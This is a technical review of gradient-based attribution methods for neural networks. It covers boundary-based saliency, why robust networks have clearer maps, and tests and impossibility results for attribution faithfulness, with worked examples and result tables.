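$$g_{\text{BSM}}(x) = \nabla f_c(x'), \qquad g_{\text{BIG}}(x) = g_{\text{IG}}(x;\, x').$$

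For example, suppose a model predicts the positive class when $f(x_1,x_2) = \min(x_1, 3x_2)$ exceeds 0. At the input $(2,1)$, the score is $\min(2,3) = 2$ and the saliency map is $(1,0)$, which is normal to the boundary at $x_1 = 0$, two units from the input. The nearest boundary point is $(2,0)$, one unit from the input. The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) uses the gradient at that point, which is $(0,3)$.

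Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero follows the line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$, where $x_1$ is always the smaller term, and gives $(2,0)$. BIG follows the line from $(2,0)$ to $(2,1)$. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 3 for the first two thirds of this line and 0 after that, so BIG gives $(0,2)$. Both attributions sum to 2, as completeness requires. Near $(2,1)$, the score depends only on $x_1$, but the smallest change that takes the input out of the positive class is a change in $x_2$.

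BIG also has a side effect that is easiest to see in the linear case. The displacement $x - x'$ points along $w$, as does the gradient, so their product is

$$g_{\text{BIG}}(x)_i = f(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2}.$$

BIG loses the sign of a weight and exaggerates differences in size. For example, weights of 3 and −1 receive attributions in the ratio 9 to 1, both positive when the score is positive. The exaggeration makes an attribution map more concentrated even when the map contains no new information about the boundary.

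### What the theorems establish

Proposition 3.2 concerns a saliency map that is robust with coefficient $\lambda$ in a neighbourhood reaching as far as $x'$. If $n$ is the normal vector at $x'$, then

$$\|n - g_{\text{SM}}(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Wang and colleagues take $n$ to be the gradient at $x'$, so the bound is the definition of attribution robustness applied to one pair of points. The bound assumes stable attributions, but adversarial training aims at stable predictions. Wang and colleagues rely on earlier experiments to link the two. Adversarial training also moves the decision boundary farther from the inputs, which loosens the bound. On ImageNet, the average distance to the boundary in their search was 0.548 for the standard network and 2.617 for a robust one. At these distances, the bound tightens only if $\lambda$ falls by more than a factor of 4.8.

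The main theorem, 3.3, replaced one in the 2021 preprint that had claimed a bound proportional to $1/\sigma$. It deals with a one-layer network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, blurred with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient of the blurred score for class $i$ works out as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_i^\top x}{\sigma\|w_i\|}\right) w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight vector of that class and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, which lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradients at two points of the same class differ by at most an amount that shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. A corollary applies this to an input and its nearest boundary point. But both gradients point along $w_i$ whatever the noise level, so the theorem concerns their length. It cannot explain why the direction of a gradient would become closer to the normal.

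The gradient of a single class score can also point in a different direction from the normal to the decision boundary when the model compares scores for several classes. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is where $f_i = f_j$, so its normal is $\nabla(f_i - f_j)$. Etmann and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that score differences determine the decision, while single scores need not, and they defined a "binarized" saliency map accordingly. BSM, however, uses the gradient of one score. Suppose $f_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $f_2 = x_2$. The boundary is $x_1 = 0$, with normal $(1,0)$, but the saliency map and BSM for class 1 are both $(1,1)$, which is 45 degrees off the normal.

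### Alignment in standard and robust networks

The experiments measure how much the gradient of the predicted class changes between an image and the nearest boundary. Wang and colleagues compared the saliency map with BSM on publicly released ResNet-50 networks. Their paper reports Euclidean ($\ell_2$) distances, and the slides for their conference talk add cosine distances. The robust networks in this table were adversarially trained against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5 (CIFAR-10) or 3 (ImageNet).

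| Dataset | $\ell_2$, standard | $\ell_2$, robust | Cosine, standard | Cosine, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.96 | 1.23 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet | 8.48 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The Euclidean distance falls by a factor of 49 on CIFAR-10 and 21 on ImageNet. Much of that may be due to shorter gradients, because Euclidean distance depends on scale, as Joo and colleagues objected. Cosine distance is unaffected by scale, so it is the fairer measure here. It falls by a factor of nine on CIFAR-10, where the angle drops from roughly 56 to 18 degrees, and by a factor of about two on ImageNet, where the angle drops from roughly 44 to 30 degrees.

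The improvement in direction is therefore real, but moderate on ImageNet. It is somewhat more impressive because the robust network's gradient changes less even though its boundary is almost five times as far away.

The group also tested the theorem's idea on a deep network, using 500 ImageNet images. The SmoothGrad attributions at an image and near the boundary became closer as $\sigma$ rose from 0.15 to 0.35. But averaging over more noise tends to shorten gradients, which could by itself reduce the $\ell_2$ distance they measured.

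All these figures depend on finding the boundary. Finding the exact nearest point on it is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so Wang and colleagues ran three attacks on the prediction and kept the closest point at which the class changed. On the standard ImageNet network, the search succeeded for 72.1% of images. For the other 27.9%, they used the last point the first attack had reached, where the class had not changed, so they computed those boundary attributions at points that were not on or across a boundary.

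### Do boundary attributions find the object?

To test whether boundary attributions highlight relevant pixels, the group used 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet images with a box drawn around the object. They excluded images whose box filled 80% or more of the picture. The table gives the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box.

| Attribution | Standard network | Robust network |
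|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| BSM | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| BIG | 0.54 | 0.74 |

BIG clearly leads on the robust network, while SmoothGrad is slightly ahead on the standard one. Wang and colleagues argue that the comparison is unequal because SmoothGrad describes a smoothed, more robust model.

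The BSM row matters more for the theory. On the standard network, the gradient at the nearest boundary puts no more attribution in the box than the gradient at the image. Both scores may be close to chance. A map spread evenly over the image would score the share of the image that the box covers. On another of the group's measures, the saliency map's overlap with the box is 0.33, which is what random signs would give if boxes covered half of each image. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single boundary is not enough and that BIG does better because it uses several. The squaring effect is another possible reason, and a comparison with squared saliency maps would help distinguish the two explanations.

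They also correlated alignment with localization across images on the standard network. Saliency maps closer to BSM tended to have a larger share of their attribution inside the box, with a correlation of 0.46. For Integrated Gradients and BIG, the correlation was 0.30. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and gradient length may contribute to it because the group measured alignment by $\ell_2$ distance. Alignment correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with the proportion of attribution inside the box that is positive and with how tightly it clusters.

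Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treating everything in the box as relevant is naive. A network may rely on the background, and then an accurate attribution should score badly. They preferred boxes to other tests because they wanted to know whether the network associates the right features with the label.

In one of their examples, the network labels an image of a black dog and a white dog "Labrador retriever". Integrated Gradients with a black baseline credits the white dog, partly because a pixel that matches the baseline always receives zero. BIG mainly credits the black dog. When the group removed the black dog, the label changed to "English foxhound", while removing the white dog left it unchanged. This is good evidence for BIG, but it comes from only one image.

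Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), by Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), is the method most similar to BIG. The technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes AGI as searching for an altered image of another class by steepest descent and adding up the gradients along the way. Its path is therefore curved, unlike BIG's straight one. BIG still scored 0.54 and 0.76 when Wang and colleagues restricted it to the kind of attack AGI uses, so a stronger search does not explain its lead over AGI.

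They also argue that curved paths break symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features receive equal credit. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, a path from zero that first raises $x_1$ and then $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$. The straight path gives each feature one half. (The paper's appendix has 1 for each, which would violate completeness.)

*Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) criticizes both BIG and AGI for searching through many images unlike any in the training data, for which gradients may mean little.

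### Rival explanations

Aligning an attribution with the normal vector of a decision boundary is not enough to make it clear. A linear classifier's gradient is exactly normal to its boundary, yet its weights can still look like noise. A full explanation must also cover why the normal vectors of robust networks resemble objects, and other researchers have offered several answers.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) distinguish features that still predict the label after small changes to the image from predictive features that an imperceptible change can reverse. Adversarial training discourages networks from using the second kind. Tsipras and colleagues added that people already ignore imperceptible changes, so a robust network should rely on features closer to those people use. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues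 (2020) tested the reverse, whether clear attributions make a network more robust. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to have small gradients that matched those of a robust network. This improved prediction robustness more than a penalty on gradient size did, so the direction of the gradient matters too. But the target gradients came from an adversarially trained network, so the new networks may have learned its features as well as its clear maps.

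A recent experiment suggests a limit to how human-like robust features are. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual choices about half the time, but the average for a pair has to be 50%, because every choice matches exactly one of the two classifiers. A better test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust models thus share some of people's category judgements, but what they respond to is not necessarily what a person would look for.

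**Alignment with the input.** Etmann and colleagues start from a linear classifier without a bias term, $b = 0$. The distance from $x$ to its boundary is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For images of a given length, a larger distance therefore means a gradient that looks more like the image. They trained networks with increasingly strong penalties on the loss gradient and found that median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet. On MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Across individual images, robustness and alignment went together on MNIST but had no visible correlation on ImageNet, so the account works there only for averages.

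Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, strengthen the theoretical basis for this idea. They consider training data so sparse that a network can fit each example independently. They prove that if the size of the network's local linear map is limited, the best classifier has gradients parallel to each training input and is maximally robust there. The local boundary is then perpendicular to the input, so this account and the boundary account coincide. In their experiments, alignment weakened as they added augmented data, so the result may apply less to densely sampled images. A gradient exactly parallel to the image would also be a copy of it, including the background, so it would look clear without showing which parts matter.

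Realistic images occupy a small, roughly smooth part of the space of all pixel values, called the data manifold. The tangent space at an image contains the small changes that keep it realistic. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues propose that attributions look meaningful to people when they lie in the tangent space. On artificial digits with a known manifold, the mean fraction of the gradient in the tangent space was 0.31 for a standard network and 0.68 for a robust one, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. When participants compared attributions of the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger fraction in 315 of 458 choices.

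Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, suggest why robust training would have this effect. A penalty on the gradient splits into two parts:

$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2.$$

The network needs the part of its gradient along the manifold to tell classes apart. Removing the perpendicular part would barely affect this, because no training images lie in that direction. Srinivas and colleagues admit that they have not rigorously proved that robust training works this way. They also refine the hypothesis, saying that the relevant manifold is that of the signal, the parts of an image that bear on its label.

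In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain why robust models' saliency maps are often sparse, with few large entries. If each pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$, the score can change by up to $\epsilon\|\nabla f\|_1$ to first order. Training against such changes penalizes the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which favours setting many of them to zero. They prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of infinite data, infinite width and vanishing $\epsilon$, using an objective that only approximates adversarial training.

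However, adversarial training may not always make attribution maps sparser. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vision systems for vehicles, reports less sparse and noisier maps after adversarial training, though sparsity increased with stronger training. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that adversarial training makes maps sparser but can also make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output.

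### Telling the explanations apart

These accounts overlap but sometimes make different predictions. Varying the attack used in training tests the sparsity account. Training against attacks of limited Euclidean length leads to a penalty on the Euclidean length of the gradient, and this penalty does not favour zeros. Srinivas and colleagues still found gradients that resemble image structure after this kind of training, and also after training with random noise, so clear maps do not require sparsity.

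Adding an irrelevant object to an image tests whether a model's gradients align with the whole input or only with the signal, the part relevant to the label. If they align with the whole input, the object should appear in the attribution. Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction. Their standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in the robust network, which favours alignment with the signal.

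If maps become clearer because they align more closely with the decision boundary, as Datta's group proposes, and alignment increases with robustness, then more robust training should keep improving them. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at many robustness strengths and compared their gradients with those of a diffusion model, which estimates how to make an image more realistic. The similarity peaked at intermediate robustness and then declined, as accuracy dropped steeply. They attribute the decline to the network becoming insensitive to changes along the manifold as well. Measuring the cosine distance between the saliency map and the true boundary normal in the same over-trained networks would show whether this counts against the boundary account. It does if the two stay aligned while the maps deteriorate, because the boundary normals themselves have then lost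 their structure. If the two drift apart, the decline is compatible with the account.

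## Whether a stable attribution is a good explanation

A program that draws the same map for every image, bright in the middle and dark at the edges, has perfect attribution robustness, but its map contains no information about the network. An explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. Where that dependence changes sharply, a faithful attribution has to change too. For example, the saliency map of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ should jump at the line $x_1 = x_2$, because the score switches there from depending on one feature to depending on the other.

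Researchers sometimes treat stability as evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes a test that replaces words without changing the model's decision and treats similar importance scores before and after as a sign of faithfulness. A constant map would pass this test because it gives every input the same scores.

There is one case in which stability does support faithfulness. If the attribution is the model's own gradient, and it is robust with coefficient $\lambda$ around $x$, then

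$$\big|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)^\top \delta\big| \le \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2.$$

A stable saliency map therefore predicts the effect of larger changes to the image. SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred model, and it has this guarantee only for that model. For $|x|$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, SmoothGrad at $x = 0.001$ is about 0.008, while the true slope is 1. The true slope is right for tiny steps, but for a step of 0.1 to the left it predicts a fall of 0.1, while the function rises by 0.098. Which number is better depends on the size of the change the user has in mind.

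### Necessity, sufficiency and proportionality

Tests of faithfulness compare an attribution with the model's behaviour. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) sorts these tests by two ideas from logic, necessity and sufficiency. A condition is necessary if a statement fails without it, and sufficient if it makes the statement true on its own.

Their test of necessity ordering removes pixels from the image, usually by setting them to black, starting with the highest-scored. It then averages the output over all the steps:

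$$N = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{m=0}^{M}\max(R_m - y_b,\; 0).$$

Here $R_m$ is the output without the top $m$ pixels, $y_b$ the output for a blank image, and $M$ the number of pixels with positive scores. A low $N$ is good, because it means that the output falls quickly. Sufficiency ordering works in the other direction. It starts from the blank image and adds pixels in the same order. In simplified form,

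$$S = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{m=0}^{M}\min(R'_m,\; y_0),$$

where $R'_m$ is the output with only the top $m$ pixels present and $y_0$ the original output. A high $S$ is good.

The group's example is the model $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a third, irrelevant feature $x_3$. All three features equal 1, and three attributions rank them differently. The averages below come from removing or adding all three features in order.

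| Attribution | Scores for $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Order | Average output when removing | Average output when adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| C | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1/2 | 3/4 |

For C, removing $x_1$ leaves the output at 1 because $x_2$ remains. Removing $x_2$ as well lowers it to 0, so the four outputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Removal cannot distinguish A from B, even though A puts the irrelevant feature first. Addition distinguishes A from B but not B from C, even though B ranks the irrelevant feature above $x_2$.

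Both tests use only the order of the scores. For the model $2x_1 + x_2$ with both inputs at 1, scores in the ratio 2 to 1 and scores in the ratio 10 to 1 give the same order, but only 2 to 1 matches the features' effects. The group therefore added a test of proportionality. It removes pixels from the top of the ranking until they account for a share $k$ of the total positive attribution, does the same from the bottom, and compares the outputs:

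$$P_k = \big|R_{\text{top}}(k) - R_{\text{bottom}}(k)\big|.$$

The final score is the average over all $k$, apart from a penalty for attributions whose positive pixels do not account for the whole output. Lower scores are better. A second version adds pixels to a blank image instead of removing them. Equal shares of the attribution should produce equal outputs, which is a weaker requirement than ordinary proportionality. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with a score of one half for each feature, removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so $P_{1/2} = 0$. Yet the output does not fall at all until the second half of the attribution is removed.

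### No single winner on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues applied these tests to 9,600 ImageNet images and the network VGG16. They multiplied saliency maps and SmoothGrad by the input before testing them, so the results don't cover the plain gradients used in the group's other papers. No method did best on every criterion. DeepLIFT did relatively well on necessity ordering. GradCAM, which computes a coarse map from one of the network's later layers and enlarges it to image size, did relatively well on sufficiency ordering but poorly on proportionality for sufficiency. Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were slightly better than the rest on proportionality for necessity.

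One result is a reason for caution about the tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the saliency map that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, did better on sufficiency than on necessity. But the group points out that it had done badly in an earlier sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli write in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that, in such checks, the method's maps stay much the same when the experimenter randomizes the model. A map that picks out edges may keep enough of the picture for the network to recognize it, whatever the network has learned.

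The group's conclusion that necessity and sufficiency are "generally mutually exclusive" is wrong as a general claim. If a model's output is $x_1$, then $x_1$ is both necessary and sufficient, and any ranking that puts it first does best on both tests. In the group's own example, attribution C has the best score on removal and ties for the best on addition.

However, for some models, no single feature order is the fastest both at restoring the output and at destroying it. Take $\max(\min(a,b), \min(c,d))$ with all four inputs at 1, which needs either $a$ and $b$ or $c$ and $d$. The order $a, b, c, d$ restores the output after two additions but takes three removals to destroy it. The order $a, c, b, d$ takes three additions and two removals. No order can do both in two steps, because the top two features would have to come from the same pair to restore the output and from different pairs to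 destroy it.

The group advises choosing an attribution method based on the question being asked. Suppose an analyst suspects that a stop-sign detector relies on the pole. If the pole is necessary for a detection, the detector will miss signs that are not on poles, and if the pole is sufficient, it may report signs where there are only poles. The group regards missed signs as more dangerous, so it would use a method that does well on necessity.

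Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) support this advice with a more general argument in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They compare a removal test, a sufficiency test and infidelity, which is the squared error when the attribution is used to predict changes in the output. They show that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, this happens because "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims, not because of measurement error, and the claim has to be determined by how the explanation is used.

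Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only together. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over all orders of adding the factors, assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

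### Blank pixels as unnatural inputs

A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the network may have lost important information, or it may be responding to the black specks themselves. Wang and colleagues call blanking an imperfect analogy for removing a condition, but they use it for every test.

Researchers have tried two main remedies. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) trains a new network on the altered images, so that they are familiar to it. However, this tests whether the remaining pixels are useful to the new network, and the original network may have relied on different ones. Remove-and-debias (ROAD) keeps the original network and replaces each removed pixel with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels.

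### Do robust models have more faithful attributions?

Datta sees explainability and robustness as closely linked. In *Machine Learning Explainability and Robustness* (2021), a tutorial at the data-mining conference KDD, Datta, Fredrikson, Wang and three colleagues attributed many apparent faults of explanations to models that lack robustness. This argument assumes that the attribution method is faithful, since otherwise a baffling map could be evidence of a poor method rather than a poor model. In a 2022 talk, *AI Monitoring & Explainability*, Datta linked explainability to the monitoring of deployed models and listed adversarial attacks, data bugs and shifts in the data among the things that can go wrong.

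If this view is right, gradients should pass more tests of faithfulness in robust networks than in ordinary ones. Shah and colleagues put this to the test at NeurIPS 2021 with a variant of ROAR called DiffROAR. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients and made two new datasets, one with only the top $k$ per cent of pixels and one with only the bottom $k$ per cent. Then they trained a fresh network on each and took the difference in test accuracy:

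$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%).$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training raised them further. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the ordinary one at $k = 10\%$.

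The robust networks may have had an unfair advantage because their gradients tend to trace the object. The shape of the region left visible can then reveal the class even if the pixel values inside it do not matter. However, Shah and colleagues got qualitatively similar results without retraining, though these were less consistent across architectures.

Shah and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew which part of each image determined its class. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless square pattern. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and their predictions almost never changed when the experimenters blanked out the pattern. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the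 robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call it feature leakage when a gradient highlights places that matter in other images of the dataset, and they proved that it occurs in an idealized network with one very wide hidden layer.

Whether leakage makes the gradient unfaithful depends on what the gradient is taken to show. The network has to check both blocks for a digit, so its score may well be sensitive to small changes in both, and the gradient correctly measures that sensitivity. But it does not correctly identify which block the network needed for this prediction. The result therefore fits Datta's view that the method describes the network correctly and that changing the network makes the description more useful.

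Newer results are mixed. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports ROAD scores for 1,000 test images per dataset. A higher score means that accuracy falls faster as the top-ranked pixels are removed.

| Dataset | Saliency map, standard | Saliency map, robust | Integrated Gradients, standard | Integrated Gradients, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
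| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Imagenette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Integrated Gradients improved on two of the three datasets, and the saliency map on one. Even these gains are hard to interpret, because the two columns come from different networks. If one network is more sensitive to missing pixels in general, its accuracy will fall faster under any ranking. Comparing each result with a random ranking on the same network would correct for this.

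In the same study, 65 graduate students rated saliency maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Their trust in the model's classification, on a five-point scale, rose from 2.02 with the standard networks' maps to 3.08 with the robust networks' maps, but the maps' ROAD score, a measure of faithfulness, barely changed on either dataset.

On German traffic signs, *Smaller is Better* found that the adversarially trained network had the least faithful maps for all three gradient methods, the opposite of what Datta's view predicts. On American signs, raising the training strength from 0.01 to 0.1 made the maps more faithful, while accuracy fell from 97% to 93%. Maps were more faithful still for networks with the less important weights removed. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that adversarial training can reduce the fidelity of explanations for data other than images,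 where robust features need not match patterns that people recognize. The experiments on clothing, objects and traffic signs all used convolutional networks, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* leaves transformers to future work.

### Evidence from language models

Language-model researchers use the same tests on words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) judges attributions for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by how quickly the probability of the original answer falls as the highest-scored parts of the input are removed. Its graph method beat the five attribution methods it builds on in all 40 comparisons on two question sets. These tests check whether the highlighted text is necessary for the answer, so they don't show whether that text would be enough to produce it.

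Deleting words also creates unnatural inputs. *Noiser* (2025) instead adds noise to the numerical representations of words, keeping it small enough to leave the prediction unchanged. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by defining an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model's training has prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. By this definition, most blanking tests on ordinary image classifiers could not establish faithfulness.

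Interventions inside a language model give a more direct test. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 internal features with the effects of strengthening or weakening each feature. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients correlated only weakly with the size of the effects, at about 0.26 to 0.28, and not significantly with their direction. For a linear classifier, the plain weights did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. A user could therefore learn a little from these attributions about which features matter, but not whether a feature pushes the output up or down.

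Stability remains a problem as well. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests attributions that identify which of a user's messages led a model to give an unsafe answer. Paraphrasing the user's messages lowered accuracy at finding the right ones from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100. The test scored attributions against known answers, so a constant attribution could not have done well merely by being stable.

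### What no attribution can guarantee

Some of these failures follow from mathematics. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that are complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. For model classes about as rich as ordinary neural networks, they proved that no user of such a method can be sure of doing better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output.

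An example with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 shows why. Model $f$ is $f(x) = x$. Model $g$ rises by 2.5 per unit until $x = 0.5$, then falls by 0.5 per unit. Both models are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature's attribution is 1 in both cases. But a small increase in the input raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The saliency map, which is 1 for $f$ and −0.5 for $g$, captures this difference but describes only small changes. If 0 is also the decision boundary, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients gives 1 for both models too, so moving the baseline to the boundary does not solve the problem.

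The theorem is about the worst case over all models in the class, and a user who knows more about the model, such as its stability, can do better. If the gradient's coefficient is $\lambda$ and the baseline lies at distance $d$, the average slope in this one-feature example differs from the slope at the input by at most $\lambda d/2$. An attribution that implies an average slope steeper than $\lambda d/2$ must therefore have the same sign as the slope at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times, which often beat complex attribution methods in their experiments.

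In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove another limit, which applies to rankings of features across a whole model. They call a ranking "stable" if it stays the same when the model is retrained, not when the input changes slightly. If two features carry nearly the same information, the model may rely mainly on the first after one training run and mainly on the second after another. A ranking that is faithful to the model each time has to reverse, so it cannot be stable. Averaging over many models gives a stable result, but the two features have to tie. In 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining changed the ranking of some features.

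A faithful attribution can still mislead readers who take it as a claim about causes in the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state. The gradient in a saliency map does give the causal effect on the model's score of slightly changing one input while the others stay fixed. But outside the model the others seldom stay fixed. For example, a loan applicant who earns more also has a lower ratio of debt to income, so the attribution for income alone does not predict the new score.
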